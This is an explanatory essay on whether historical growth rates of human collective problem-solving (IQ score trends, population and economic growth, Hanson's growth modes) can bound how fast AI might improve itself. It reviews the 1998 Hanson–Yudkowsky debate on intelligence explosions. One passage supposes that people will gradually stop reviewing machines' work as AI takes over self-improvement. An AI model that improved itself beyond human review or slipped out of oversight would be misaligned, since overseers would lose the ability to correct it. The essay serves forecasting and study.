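# Historical growth rates of human collective problem-solving as a baseline for AI takeoff

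## The question and the 1998 argument behind it

Over recorded history, people have become much better at solving problems together. There are more of them, more of them have been to school, they inherit a larger stock of science, and they work with tools such as writing and computers. Some forecasters use the rate of that improvement as a baseline, or first guess, for how fast artificial intelligence (AI) could improve once AI systems help to build their own successors. They want to estimate the length of the takeoff, the period in which AI goes from roughly human ability to far beyond it. Guesses have ranged from a few weeks to a century.

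An early version of the argument comes from the economist Robin Hanson. In 1998 he asked 34 people to comment on the "singularity", mathematician and science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge's name for the moment when minds smarter than ours start to drive technical progress. Thirteen responded, and two weeks of open debate followed that September on the Extropians mailing list, a forum for enthusiasts of radical technology (Hanson 1998, *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept*). Hanson's own comment rested on two trends. Average intelligence test scores had risen substantially during the twentieth century, by about three points a decade (the Flynn effect), but the rise had not accelerated. Computers had also made engineers "smarter" in practice for decades, yet Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip, had not sped up. Hanson's explanation was that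 the engineers' design tasks had become harder at the same time.

### The claims Hanson was answering

The idea he was attacking goes back to the statistician I. J. Good, who in 1965 imagined an "ultraintelligent" machine that far outdoes the cleverest person at every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is one of those activities, the machine could design a better machine, which could design a better one still. Good called the result an "intelligence explosion". He thought it more likely than not that someone would build the first ultraintelligent machine before 2000.

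Vinge (1993), in *The Coming Technological Singularity*, gave a later date, writing that he would be surprised if greater-than-human intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030. He also argued, by analogy with evolution, that change would then be fast. Most animals adapt little faster than natural selection allows, but people can run "what if" experiments in their heads and so solve many problems thousands of times faster. Machines that run such experiments even faster should open a similar gap over people. Vinge wondered what the world would look like a month or two, or even a day or two, after greater-than-human intelligence arrived.

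In *Singularity - Clarifying Timing Claims* (1998), Hanson disputed only the timing of Vinge's singularity. He thought most thoughtful people would grant that almost anything might happen in a billion years, but Vinge expected a singularity within a few years. Hanson read Vinge as claiming that progress speeds up as the processors doing the thinking get faster, and he saw two problems with that claim in the historical record. Progress had accelerated enormously over the past hundred thousand years, although the human brain ran at the same speed throughout. Computers also became vastly faster during the twentieth century, yet general progress hardly sped up.

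His comment also criticized the mechanism. He suspected that many readers of Vinge pictured a single engineer trying to make itself 1% smarter. The outcome depends on how hard each further improvement is to find, as some invented numbers show. Suppose that being 1% smarter cuts the time for any mental task by a factor of 1.01, and that each further 1% is exactly as hard to find as the one before. If the first improvement takes a month, the second takes 1/1.01 of a month and the third 1/1.01². The infinite series adds up to 101 months, so ability reaches infinity in under eight and a half years. If each improvement is instead 1% harder to find than the last, the added difficulty cancels the added intelligence, so every step takes a month and ability grows by a steady 1% a month. If the difficulty rises faster than that, each step takes longer than the one before and growth slows down.

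Hanson expected one of the slower cases, because people make the easy improvements first. Schools teach the most valuable concepts early, and the benefit of further schooling eventually tails off. Factory workers get faster with practice, but by less and less.

### Three shapes of growth, and how to measure them

The engineer's three possible outcomes correspond to a distinction that matters for every data series on this subject. For example, three quantities could each start at 1 and reach 2 after ten years.

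| Year | Linear | Exponential | Faster than exponential |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 15 | 2.5 | 2.8 | 4 |
| 17.5 | 2.75 | 3.4 | 8 |
| 19 | 2.9 | 3.7 | 20 |
| 20 | 3 | 4 | no finite value |

The linear quantity gains the same amount every year, so its percentage growth keeps falling. The exponential one gains the same percentage every year and doubles each decade. In the last column, the percentage growth rate is proportional to the quantity's size, so the first doubling takes ten years, the next five, and the next two and a half, and the quantity approaches infinity at year 20, a singularity in the mathematical sense. Measurements from years 0 and 10 alone can't distinguish the three patterns, which is one reason forecasters want long records.

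To compare records of different lengths, it helps to turn each into a continuous growth rate. If a quantity grows by a factor F over T years, then

rate = ln(F) / T, and doubling time = 0.693 / rate,

where ln is the natural logarithm and 0.693 is ln(2). Something that triples in 50 years grows at 1.099/50, or 2.2% a year, and doubles about every 32 years. Hanson (1998), in *Is a singularity just around the corner?*, gave rough doubling times for the last few centuries, and for the last half-century in the case of computing. They convert as follows:

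| Quantity | Doubling time | Continuous growth rate |
|---|---|---|
| World population | 70 years | 1.0% a year |
| Consumption per person | 35 years | 2.0% a year |
| Scientific progress | 15 years | 4.6% a year |
| Computing power | 2 years | 35% a year |

Continuous rates have the convenience that they add up when the quantities multiply. Total consumption is people times consumption per person, so it grew at about 3% a year and doubled roughly every 23 years. (At high rates the continuous figure drifts away from the ordinary annual one. Computing power that doubles every two years is 41% higher after one year, though its continuous rate is 35%.)

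Hanson's main economic point was that a one-time improvement in thinking permanently raises an economy's output but not its growth rate. Suppose an economy grows at 3% a year, and an invention makes everyone's thinking 10% more productive, once. Output jumps by up to 10%, depending on how much of production consists of thinking, and then continues to grow at 3%. Hanson added that the large economic literature on growth gave little support to any simple link between an economy's growth rate and either the intelligence of its people or the clock speed of its machines.

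This settles the case of a single jump in intelligence, but Good and Vinge described a chain of jumps, each making the next easier to reach. The argument works against a chain only if the difficulty of further jumps keeps pace with the gains in intelligence. Hanson's evidence for that was test scores and Moore's law. Both support the claim, but they come from a period when the help engineers received grew at a moderate speed, so they don't show what would happen if it grew much faster.

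Hanson conceded that growth might speed up as the world economy gets bigger, and that smarter workers make it bigger. But he argued that this process would have been running for millennia, so the accelerating historical trend already includes it, and there is no reason to expect growth faster than that trend. This argument is the starting point for using human history as a baseline.

### "The Flynn effect improves brains, not evolution"

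The sharpest reply came from Eliezer Yudkowsky, who was then working on designs for a "seed AI", a program that would rewrite its own code to become more intelligent. In December 1998 another member of the list, Billy Brown, argued that technology takes more work to improve as it advances. Hanson reposted his passage about test scores and Moore's law in support, and Yudkowsky (1998), in *Re: Challenge of Design Complexity*, objected that none of these examples contained feedback. Evolution designed the human brain, and higher test scores don't make evolution a better designer. Better chips and design software don't change the engineer's brain either. A designer of fixed ability works through a list of possible improvements, best first, and runs short of good ones. But if the designer is improved, Yudkowsky argued, it draws up a new list, with entries that the old one could not have contained.

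Hanson (1998) replied within hours that this was a theory of a "magic something else". Test scores had risen, knowledge had grown, and communication and design aids had improved, yet Yudkowsky counted none of this as an improvement in intelligence. Perhaps some very powerful ingredient had yet to be improved, or perhaps it did not exist. Michael Lorrey (1998) then proposed a more modest reading of Yudkowsky, in which better food and schooling bring people closer to a limit on human intelligence, and feedback begins only when someone raises that limit. Even then, Lorrey expected the easy gains to come first and later ones to take more effort.

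Yudkowsky and Hanson had already discussed this at greater length in September. Yudkowsky (1998), in *Re: Human AI to superhuman*, described evolution improving humans as B improving A and a seed AI as C improving C, and argued that the two processes should follow quite different paths. Hanson (1998), in *Singularity: Human AI to superhuman*, pointed out that human genes had barely changed in fifty thousand years and that nearly all the improvement since then was cultural. He argued that culture is already a case of C improving C, because it can change what adults teach children and thereby change itself.

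Hanson has the stronger argument on this point. The line about the Flynn effect is true, but evolution had long since stopped being the main reason people became more capable. The remaining part of Yudkowsky's objection concerns the strength of the loop. A better-taught generation takes about twenty years to grow up and start teaching, and it cannot edit its own brains, while a program might edit itself directly and often. Yudkowsky returned to such differences in a long 2013 paper.

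In his last post in the December thread, Yudkowsky (1998) turned to prehistory. He wrote that Neanderthals, too, could have pointed to their sharper stones and their few new words and seen no need for a "something else", and still the Cro-Magnons came. He preferred to learn from evolutionary ages and let Hanson learn from economies. By his count, one age had lasted three million years and the present one fifty thousand, and the next would last a few weeks at most. The record he cites doesn't support that last figure. The present age is shorter than the earlier one by a factor of 60, and applying the same factor again gives an age of about 830 years. The "few weeks" must therefore come from his theory of self-improvement.

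Hanson had made a related point in September. He said that the great transitions in human history look like jumps in the growth rate rather than the level. The number of Cro-Magnons, for example, did not rise a hundredfold within a few years. He took this as a sign that growth rates might well jump again, and in 2000 he tried to quantify that possibility. He did not rule out a singularity but objected, as he explained in a later post, *Singularity: The Trendline Argument*, that its supporters had neither said clearly what it was nor given a coherent argument for it.

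The day after the December exchange, Brown (1998), in *RE: Challenge of Design Complexity*, wrote down a formula that shows where the two men part:

progress per unit of time = (R × P × I) / (T × C)

Here R is the resources each researcher has, P the number of researchers, I their average intelligence, T the level of technology already reached (which stands in for difficulty), and C the time and effort that communication takes. Hanson claims that I has been rising for a century and that T has cancelled the effect. Yudkowsky thinks the kind of intelligence that matters has not changed since the Stone Age. Brown attributed most of the recent speed-up to growth in R and P and to the fall in C, and expected a rising I to add to it. He offered the formula as a rough guide and did not fit it to any data.

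### A civilisation that already improves itself

Damien Sullivan took a third position in the September debate, suggesting that the singularity had already happened or was under way. No one person fully understands a Boeing 747, but companies can build them because language, writing, money and law let thousands of people combine into something that no individual mind could match. Sullivan also disputed Yudkowsky's picture of chip design as the work of unaided brains. Engineers use one generation of chips to lay out and simulate the next, and he doubted that they could design current chips in two years without the earlier ones. The next step would be for computers to come up with the ideas as well, but he saw no reason why that should turn exponential growth into an explosion.

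Tim Tyler makes the same case more fully in *The Intelligence Explosion Is Happening Now*. He argues that an intelligence explosion requires only an intelligent system that can modify itself, not Good's ultraintelligent machine, and that people together with their machines are such a system. Programs already test other programs, reorganise them and translate them into machine code. Tyler expects people to withdraw from the process gradually, reviewing the machines' work less and less often, so he expects no sudden break when the last person leaves.

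If Sullivan and Tyler are right, the measured growth of the past already includes the feedback that Yudkowsky thought was missing, and human history is a much fairer comparison for AI than he allowed. But past growth rates still don't set an upper limit for AI. People perform some of the slowest steps in the present loop, and the loop could speed up considerably as machines take over those steps, even gradually.

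This position relies on a wider idea of intelligence than the one tests measure. Effective intelligence is the problem-solving ability of people together with their tools, knowledge and organisation. The idea is older than the singularity debate. In *Augmenting Human Intellect* (1962), the computing pioneer Douglas Engelbart wanted to raise people's capability to understand and solve complex problems, and he treated a person and their devices and methods as a single system. Collective ability, which is what a laboratory, a firm or a whole civilisation can do, can grow a great deal even if individual ability, which is what one person can do alone with a pencil in an examination room, stays the same. Vinge remarked in 1993 that someone with a PhD and a good workstation could probably get top marks on any written intelligence test. The person and workstation together have a higher effective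 intelligence than the person alone, although the person's individual ability has not changed.

Effective intelligence has no natural unit. Hanson (1998), in another post to the September thread, proposed measuring it by income. He argued that intelligence matters because it solves real problems, and that what thinkers can earn reflects how well they solve them. Yudkowsky had already written that he neither knew nor cared about rapid economic growth, and that he was forecasting specific events, such as a machine with a billion times a human's raw power. Hanson asked what "a billion times" could mean, since computers were already that much faster than people at arithmetic.

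### Forecasting from similar cases

The underlying disagreement is about method. Hanson was taking what forecasters call the outside view, predicting a case from the record of similar past cases rather than from its own details. In *Re: Singularity: Human AI to superhuman*, Hanson (1998) listed candidate precedents, including the evolution of the biosphere, world economic growth, animal learning, the growth of cities, scientific progress and advances in computer hardware, and asked which of them Yudkowsky would accept as relevant.

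Yudkowsky (1998) replied the same day, "None, of course." He argued that facts about cognitive science and hardware would drive the event, not resemblances to earlier events, and that nobody could have predicted Cro-Magnons by extrapolating from Neanderthals. He also applied this objection to analogies that favoured his own side, although by December he was drawing lessons from evolutionary ages. When Hanson asked for a theory to replace the analogies, and for evidence behind it, Yudkowsky said that the valid reasons were accessible only through technical knowledge, which left other people with very little to check.

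The outside view can at least be checked, but its answer depends on which cases one picks, and this is a serious weakness. Tyler quotes an estimate by the roboticist Hans Moravec that the largest nervous systems doubled in size about every fifteen million years. Hanson's figure for computing power is a doubling every two years. Both measure something like growing intelligence, but the rates differ by a factor of more than seven million. The growth rate of human collective problem-solving falls between the two, and it has the advantage of describing the process that produces AI.

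Evidence on how fast human collective problem-solving has improved comes from test scores, long-run economic growth, the scientific record, the returns to research effort and the spread of tools for thinking. Together, these give a range of rates to compare with AI's measured progress. The harder questions, which come after that comparison, are which features of AI could let it improve faster than humans have and whether its improvement would sustain itself.

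## How much individual minds have improved, by test scores

Intelligence tests come closest to measuring individual ability, so a rise in average scores between generations might mean that people's minds have become more capable, apart from any progress in libraries or computers. Hanson's figure of three points a decade came from the record of these scores, which now covers about a century and millions of people. The record includes declines as well as gains, and test points do not convert directly into a growth rate.

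### How Flynn found the rise

An intelligence quotient (IQ) compares a person with other people. Before releasing a test, publishers "norm" it by giving it to a large sample meant to represent the population. They set the sample's average raw score to 100 and its standard deviation, a measure of spread, to 15. If scores follow a normal (bell-shaped) curve, about two-thirds of people fall between 85 and 115, and about one in 740 scores above 145.

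Publishers periodically test a new sample and reset the average to 100, so a population could improve for a hundred years while its average IQ on the current test stayed at 100. The political scientist James Flynn uncovered the rise by comparing old norms with new ones. If the same group of people averages 106 on a test normed in 1950 and 100 on one normed in 1970, average performance rose by about six points between those dates. Flynn's 1984 study of American tests found a total rise of 14 points between 1932 and 1978, or 0.3 points a year, according to *People Are Getting Dumber*, a Reason magazine article about the later decline.

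A second method is to give one unchanged test to successive generations. *To g or Not to g?* (Giangrande, Womack and colleagues, 2026) applied both methods to 1,187 twins from around Louisville, Kentucky, who took three editions of the same children's test between 1957 and 1999. On a given edition, children born later scored about three points higher per decade. Scores also dropped by a total of about 11 points over the two changes to newly normed editions. The first method can mislead if new editions contain easier or harder questions, and the second can mislead if later samples attract different families. Both methods show a substantial rise in the same group of children, so neither flaw is likely to explain it alone.

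### Larger gains in reasoning than in knowledge

Psychologists distinguish fluid intelligence, the ability to solve unfamiliar problems such as finding the next number in a series, from crystallised intelligence, learned knowledge such as vocabulary. *One Century of Global IQ Gains* (Pietschnig and Voracek, 2015) combined 271 samples from 31 countries, with almost four million participants, and found that the two had risen at different speeds.

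| Type of test | Average gain, points a decade | Gain in the latest stretch |
|---|---|---|
| Fluid reasoning | 4.1 (1924–2013) | 2.2 (1985–2013) |
| Full battery of mixed tests | 2.8 (1909–2013) | 2.3 (from the mid-1970s) |
| Crystallised knowledge | 2.1 (1912–2011) | 0.4 (1987–2011) |

Scores on tests of spatial ability, such as recognising a rotated cube, rose by an average of 3.0 points a decade. The pace of improvement varied widely over time. On full test batteries, scores rose by 0.8 points a decade in the early twentieth century, 7.2 from the 1920s to the mid-1930s, 2.1 from then until 1947, and 3.0 from then until 1976, after which gains slowed again. Growth was fastest from the 1920s to the mid-1930s and slower afterwards, with no sign of the steady acceleration that a strongly self-improving process would produce.

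Other reviews report similar averages. A 2014 meta-analysis by Trahan and colleagues, summarised in Dworak, Revelle and Condon's *Looking for Flynn effects in a recent online U.S. adult sample* (2023), used American and British studies and test manuals from 1951 to 2010. It found a gain of 2.3 points a decade, or 2.9 without the older data.

The main conclusion of Wongupparaj, Kumari and Morris (2019) was that scores rose faster in low-income countries, as King's College London's *Intelligence test meta-analysis supports Flynn effect* reports. Their paper, *IQ score gains over 65 years worldwide*, contains data from 744 samples of people who took Raven's matrices between 1950 and 2014. In this test of fluid reasoning, the taker completes a geometric pattern. Pietschnig and Voracek cite an extreme case from rural Kenya, where children gained about 1.8 points a year between 1984 and 1998.

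### Slowdown and reversal

In several rich countries, intelligence test scores have stopped rising or started to fall. *The secular trend of intelligence test scores*, a study of Danish men born between 1940 and 2000, cites a review that found falling scores in seven European countries among people tested between 1975 and 2012.

Norway is the most informative case because its army tested nearly all young men. The average score rose from 99.5 for men born in 1962 to 102.3 for those born in 1975, then fell to 99.4 for those born in 1989. Some researchers suspected that the decline was genetic. They thought less able parents had more children, and that better schooling and health had hidden the effect until those improvements stopped. Others pointed to immigration.

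Comparing brothers can test these ideas. Full brothers have the same parents, and a younger brother has no reason to inherit worse genes than an older one. If the decline came from genes or a changing mix of families, it should appear between families but not within them. Bratsberg and Rogeberg (2018), in *Flynn effect and its reversal are both environmentally caused*, estimated that scores fell by 0.33 points a year within families and 0.34 across them. The two estimates for the earlier rise were almost as close.

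The close match depends on statistical corrections. In *Norwegian IQ scores are falling*, Bratsberg (2019) explains that a simpler calculation had given a much smaller decline within families. The full calculation adjusted for changes in the gap between older and younger brothers, and for a growing number of men with missing scores, whose brothers tended to score poorly. Even the simpler one showed a rise and then a fall among brothers, so something in the environment must have changed, though Bratsberg and Rogeberg did not identify what.

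The American evidence is less clear. Dworak and colleagues analysed answers from 394,378 adults who took a free online personality survey with some reasoning questions between 2006 and 2018. For people aged 18 to 60, the overall score fell by an average of 0.013 standard deviations a year, or about two IQ points a decade. The team had set the threshold for a Flynn effect or its reversal at 0.02 a year, and only 12 of the 43 single-year age groups reached it, mostly those aged 18 to 24. Verbal reasoning scores stayed flat, while scores for three-dimensional rotation, which the survey added in 2011, rose by the equivalent of 4.5 IQ points a decade. Northwestern University's press release, *Americans’ IQ scores are lower in some areas, higher in one* (2023), overstated these results by describing a reversal in every category except one.

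A 2018 review by Flynn and Michael Shayer, also mentioned in Reason, found that Americans kept gaining at the usual 0.3 points a year from 1989 to 2014. The samples may explain part of the disagreement. People found Dworak's online survey through search engines and social media, and nearly two-thirds were women. The researchers compared people of the same age, sex or education, so a shift in any one of these is unlikely to have caused the decline. But the kind of people who take an online quiz, and how hard they try, could have changed over 13 years.

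Newer European results are mixed. Oberleiter, Patzl and colleagues (2024) compared German 15-year-olds tested in 2012, 2018 and 2022 on completing sequences of geometric figures, and found that scores fell by 4.7 to 5.2 points a decade. The task measures fluid reasoning, where gains had been largest. *Generational IQ test score changes and the positive manifold of intelligence* reports that scores among Austrian air force pilots and air traffic controllers rose on all twelve subtests between 1992 and 2007. On the three subtests with data up to 2016, scores had risen for verbal fluency and memory for digits but fallen by 0.3 points a year for verbal analogies. The German sample is better evidence about the general population because it represents a whole age group, while the Austrian study compared only about 200 people, all from unusual occupations.

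### Possible causes

Longer and better schooling accounts for some of the rise. Pietschnig and Voracek note that knowledge scores rose, adults gained more than children on reasoning and spatial tests, and most kinds of score rose faster where income per person grew faster. But schooling should help most with learned knowledge, and fluid reasoning scores rose about twice as fast as knowledge scores. Infants' scores have also risen, and substantial gains remain after researchers adjust for education.

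Nutrition and health could explain other parts. Pietschnig and Voracek suggest that hunger and stress slowed the gains around the Second World War. They did not test the idea, and in their data the slowdown begins in 1935, before the war. Cuts in lead exposure may have helped too, but only from the 1970s, when countries started to restrict leaded petrol and paint.

People have also become more practised at taking tests. On a timed multiple-choice test, a quick guess scores higher on average than a blank. Studies that measured guessing directly found that it contributed to the gains, but much of the rise remained after they corrected for it, and scores were already rising before such tests became common. Exposure to screens is a weaker explanation, since the Kenyan children had little access to them and experienced video-game players do no better than others on Raven's matrices.

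Pietschnig and Voracek attribute the overall pattern mainly to a slower "life history", a term from evolutionary biology for how people in safe and healthy conditions tend to mature later and invest more in fewer children. They explain the differences between types of test partly by social multipliers, in which a more capable society raises the ability of each person in it. If they are right about the multipliers, the Flynn effect contained some of the feedback that Yudkowsky thought was missing, but too little to keep the gains from fading.

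Several of these causes have natural limits. Once nearly everyone is well fed and finishes school, further improvement in nutrition or schooling adds little. The faster gains in poor countries and the slowdown in rich ones fit both this explanation and Lorrey's idea of a fixed limit on human intelligence.

### Do the scores still measure the same thing?

Taken literally, a gain of 2.8 points a decade from 1909 to 2013 means the average person of 1909 would score about 71 by 2013 norms, close to the level at which psychologists consider diagnosing intellectual disability. Since the people of 1909 ran factories, railways and universities, at least part of the rise in scores must come from something narrower than general competence.

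Psychologists approach this problem by testing for measurement invariance. A test has this property across generations if two people of equal ability, born decades apart, have the same expected score on each part of it. A question about a word that has gone out of use breaks this condition, because a young person is more likely to miss it than an equally able older person. To check a whole test, researchers fit a statistical model in which underlying abilities produce the scores, then require the links between abilities and scores to be the same for every generation. If the model still fits, a difference in scores plausibly reflects a difference in ability. If the fit becomes much worse, the test doesn't measure the same thing in every generation.

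Even an invariant test might measure only a narrow skill. People who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others, and psychologists summarise this tendency as a single statistical factor called g, or general ability. If a rise in g had produced all the gains, scores should have risen most on the tests most closely tied to g. Pietschnig and Voracek found that scores on those tests rose less than on others.

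In Giangrande and colleagues' Louisville data, eight of the eleven subtests had gained more or less than their correlations with g would predict, typically more for visual puzzles and less for verbal questions. The deviations were small to moderate, and the researchers judged that a model with a general gain of 3.1 points a decade described the data reasonably well, although it fitted poorly by some of the usual statistical standards. They reject the view that gains unrelated to g are "hollow", arguing that iodine deficiency and brain injury damage some abilities more than others and nobody considers that damage unimportant.

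The Norwegian army has used the same test since 1954, with sections on figure matrices, word similarities and mathematical reasoning. In *Reevaluating the Flynn effect, and the reversal*, Nordmo, Norrøne and Lang-Ree (2025) found that the rise in scores came from skill specific to the matrices, and the decline mainly from specific skills with words and numbers. They attribute neither change to general intelligence (g). The decline may also be partly due to dated vocabulary questions and young people's use of digital tools for arithmetic, according to *Cognitive Testing Practices for Basic Military Training in the Nordic Countries*, a review of military testing.

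Comparing brothers can't rule out that scores fell because words in the test became outdated, since those words are as unfamiliar to a younger brother as to other men his age. Bratsberg and Rogeberg's result shows that genes did not cause the decline, but not that young Norwegians became worse at thinking in general.

The measurements are more reliable in other places. Oberleiter and colleagues used invariance methods to separate real change from the effects of moving the test from paper to computer, and the German decline remained. *Increasing IQ Test Scores and Decreasing g* reports that six Austrian subtests worked the same way in 2005, 2011 and 2018. The links between abilities seemed to weaken slightly over those years, but the change was too small to distinguish from chance. *Inconsistent Flynn effect patterns may be due to a decreasing positive manifold* (2024) gives stronger evidence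 of such weakening and suggests that people are specialising more.

Specialisation could make groups better at solving problems while leaving g unchanged or even lowering it. A team with one excellent programmer and one excellent writer can often do more than a team of two people who are fairly good at both, but individual tests cannot measure that gain.

### From points to a growth rate

A percentage growth rate requires a scale with a true zero. Twenty degrees Celsius is not twice as hot as 10 degrees, because zero on that scale is only the freezing point of water. IQ has no true zero either. A rise from 100 to 115 looks like 15%, or 0.28% a year over 50 years. If test publishers had chosen an average of 500 and a standard deviation of 100, the same improvement would run from 500 to 600, which is 20%. With an average of zero, the percentage would be undefined. Raw scores don't solve the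 problem, since a publisher could lower the percentage by adding ten easy questions that everyone gets right.

Counts of people do have a true zero. If difficult research depends on people above some high level of ability, forecasters can ask how quickly the share of people above that level has grown. Suppose the average rises by 15 points over 50 years, which is 0.3 points a year, and the spread stays the same. A score of 145 on the old norms was three standard deviations above the old average, and it is two above the new one. Under a normal curve, the share of people above it goes from 0.135% to 2.28%, a factor of about 17. The continuous growth rate is

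ln(16.9) / 50 = 5.7% a year,

with a doubling time of about 12 years. A modest shift in the average therefore has a very large effect at the extreme. The result also depends on where one draws the line. The share above the old 130 mark grows sevenfold, or 3.9% a year, and the share above the old 160 mark about 43-fold, or 7.5% a year.

The figure of nearly 6% is probably too high, partly because it assumes that people at the top gained as much as everyone else. According to the review of Nordic military testing, Denmark's gains from the 1950s to the 1980s were largest among lower scorers. If lower scorers improve and top scorers don't, the average rises and the spread narrows. But the evidence is mixed. Trahan's group found similar gains across ability levels in their full data, and Dworak and colleagues describe a study of American adolescents between the late 1980s and the early 2000s in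 which higher scorers gained and lower scorers lost ground.

Ordinary tests also provide little information about people of very high ability. A norming sample of 2,000 people would include only about three with IQs above 145. *Large-Scale Item-Level Analysis of the Figural Matrices Test* (Helland-Riise, Norrøne and Andersson, 2024) found that the Norwegian army's matrices test is generally imprecise for high scorers, so even scores from a very large number of conscripts reveal little about the most able.

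The calculation also assumes that every point is a gain in the ability research needs. If two-thirds of the rise came from familiarity with tests and narrow skills with patterns, only five points would reflect that ability. The following table shows how much these assumptions matter, using invented values for the spread and the general share of the gain.

| Assumption about the 50 years | Growth in share above the old 145 mark | Continuous rate |
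|---|---|---|
| 15-point gain, same spread | 17-fold | 5.7% a year |
| 15-point gain, standard deviation falls to 12 | 4.6-fold | 3.1% a year |
| 5-point gain, same spread | 2.8-fold | 2.1% a year |
| 15-point gain, standard deviation falls to 10 | none | 0% a year |

We can't tell from the evidence which row is closest to the truth, but the first requires the most favourable reading of both disputed points. Rates of 2 or 3% a year are easier to defend for the middle of the twentieth century. For rich countries since the 1990s, the rate may be near zero or negative. These rates are for the share of the population above the mark, so if the population grows by 1% a year, the number of people above it grows one percentage point faster than the share does.

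## Population, group size and long-run economic growth

A larger population contains more people at every level of ability, and once one of them has a good idea, such as a better design for a plough, any number of others can use it at the same time. Population growth might therefore make a society better at solving problems even if individual minds don't change. Records of population and economic output go back much further than test scores, though the oldest figures are closer to educated guesses than measurements.

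### Kremer's loop between people and ideas

The best-known model of this process comes from Kremer's *Population Growth and Technological Change* (1993). Kremer assumed, like Thomas Malthus, that technology limits how many people the land can feed and, like the economists Simon Kuznets and Julian Simon, that more people means more inventors.

Let A be the level of technology and p the population, on a fixed amount of land. Then

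output = A × p^α,

where α is less than 1 because each extra worker on the same land adds less than the last. Output per person is A × p^(α − 1), which falls as the population rises. Suppose that the population grows whenever output per person is above some level s, and shrinks whenever it is below. It then settles at

p = (A / s)^(1/(1 − α)).

In the long run, better technology raises population rather than income per person. If land's share of output, 1 − α, is one-third (Kremer calls this a generous estimate), then technology that is 1% better eventually supports about 3% more people.

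The other half of the loop runs from people to ideas. Each person has the same small chance of inventing something, and each invention improves technology by a given percentage. Technology therefore grows at the rate g × p, where g measures how inventive the average person is. Population grows 1/(1 − α) times as fast as technology, so

growth rate of population = k × p, where k = g / (1 − α).

A population that starts at size p₀ reaches p₀ / (1 − k p₀ t) after t years. This becomes infinite after 1/(k p₀) years, when the denominator reaches zero. Growing from any size p to 2p takes 1/(2kp) years, so each doubling takes half as long as the one before.

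The economist Charles Jones objected that it is arbitrary to assume each invention raises technology by a fixed percentage, since each might instead add a fixed amount. Kremer showed that growth would still accelerate in that case, but less sharply. The growth rate would rise with roughly the two-thirds power of population, so a population eight times as large would grow about four times as fast.

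### Testing the loop

Kremer collected estimates of world population going back a million years. Growth rates calculated from his figures since the end of the last ice age look like this:

| Period | Population at the start | Continuous growth rate | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 BC to AD 1 | 4 million | 0.04% a year | 1,850 years |
| 1 to 1600 | 170 million | 0.07% a year | 950 years |
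| 1600 to 1800 | 545 million | 0.25% a year | 280 years |
| 1800 to 1900 | 900 million | 0.6% a year | 120 years |
| 1900 to 1960 | 1.6 billion | 1.0% a year | 67 years |
| 1960 to 1990 | 3.0 billion | 1.9% a year | 37 years |

In his main regression, the population growth rate rises by 0.52 percentage points for every extra billion people, and the predicted rate at a population of zero is close to zero, as the model requires. The regression fits the earlier periods less well. Between the years 1 and 1600, when the population averaged around 270 million, it predicts growth of 0.14% a year, about twice the recorded figure.

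With a starting population of three billion in 1960, the same slope also gives an infinite population around 2023. In 1960, the cyberneticist Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues fitted a similar curve and, presumably as a joke, gave the date as Friday, 13 November 2026. The actual population is now a little over eight billion.

The population record is hard to explain by technology speeding up by itself, with population only following. Kremer calculated that if population growth did not contribute, each doubling of the level of technology would have to make technology grow eight times as fast to match the record. Technology roughly doubled in the decades after the Second World War without any such acceleration.

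A second test uses the natural experiment created around 10,000 BC, when melting ice raised the seas and flooded the land bridges between several parts of the world. If these regions had similar population densities at first, the larger ones began with more inventors and should have advanced faster. Kremer chose the value of k that reproduces the Old World's estimated population density in 1500, then calculated the densities the model implies for the other regions.

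| Region | Land area, million km² | People per km² around 1500 | Model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old World | 84 | 4.85 | (used to set k) |
| Americas | 38 | 0.36 | 0.056 |
| Mainland Australia | 7.7 | 0.026 | 0.034 |
| Tasmania | 0.068 | 0.018 to 0.074 | 0.031 |

In 1500, the regions with more land had more advanced technology. The Americas had cities and elaborate calendars, mainland Australia had boomerangs and spear-throwers, and Tasmania lacked both. On Flinders Island, which covers 680 square kilometres, the last inhabitants died out about 4,000 years after the sea isolated them. If technology were unrelated to initial population, the chance of the five regions falling in this order would be 1 in 120.

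This is suggestive, but five cases can't separate the effect of population from the other advantages of a large landmass, such as more wild plants and animals to domesticate. The model also underestimates the population density of the Americas by a factor of six. Kremer thought errors in the ancient population figures and differences in land quality might explain part of the gap.

### Why the acceleration stopped

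World population growth peaked at 2.1% a year in 1968 and had fallen by half by 2020. Kremer's fuller model explains such a slowdown by rising incomes, without famine or a shortage of land. The simple version assumes that population adjusts immediately to better technology, but births can only add people so fast. Once technology improves faster than population can grow, output per person starts to rise. At first, higher incomes keep more children alive. Beyond some level they lead to smaller families, because parents give up more earnings to raise a child and spend more on each child's education. Population growth then slows while incomes continue to climb.

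This removed one link from the feedback loop, since extra output no longer produces extra people. Technology could still have accelerated if countries had put enough of their new wealth into research. But output per person in the leading economies has grown at about 2% a year since 1900 with no sign of speeding up, according to *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?*, a report by the grant-maker Open Philanthropy. Some economists expect AI to restore the link, because output can buy more computers much as it once fed more people.

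### Hanson's growth modes

In *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (1998, revised 2000), Robin Hanson interpreted the same history as a few long periods of steady growth with jumps between them. He used world output estimates by the economic historian Bradford DeLong (1998), but replaced the pre-10,000 BC figures with newer ones based partly on genetics. In his preferred model, three exponential curves overlap, and a separate parameter controls how gradually each gives way to the next.

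| Mode | Doubling time | Continuous growth rate | Becomes the largest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Foraging | 224,000 years | 0.0003% a year | 2 million BC |
| Farming | 909 years | 0.08% a year | about 4900 BC |
| Industry | 6.3 years | 11% a year | 2020 |

The last row shows the speed that industry would eventually reach on its own. Hanson estimated that the world economy was doubling about every 15 years around 2000, because he thought the change from farming to industry was only half complete.

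Hanson's simplest explanation for why faster growth didn't start earlier is that a new growth mode needs a minimum scale or density before it can work. It may then start as a small, fast-growing sector that has little effect on the economy as a whole until it is large. Farming populations, for example, seem to have grown for several thousand years before they outnumbered foragers.

To forecast a fourth growth mode, Hanson assumed that the next jump would resemble earlier ones. The change from foraging to farming shortened the doubling time by a factor of 246, and the change from farming to industry shortened it by a factor of 144. He also compared foraging with the evolution of the largest animal brains, which doubled in size every 34 million years, and got a factor of about 150. Dividing industry's doubling time of 6.3 years by these factors gives a next doubling time of 1.3 to 2.3 weeks.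 If industry lasts for as many doublings as farming or foraging did, the change would come around 2067 or 2075.

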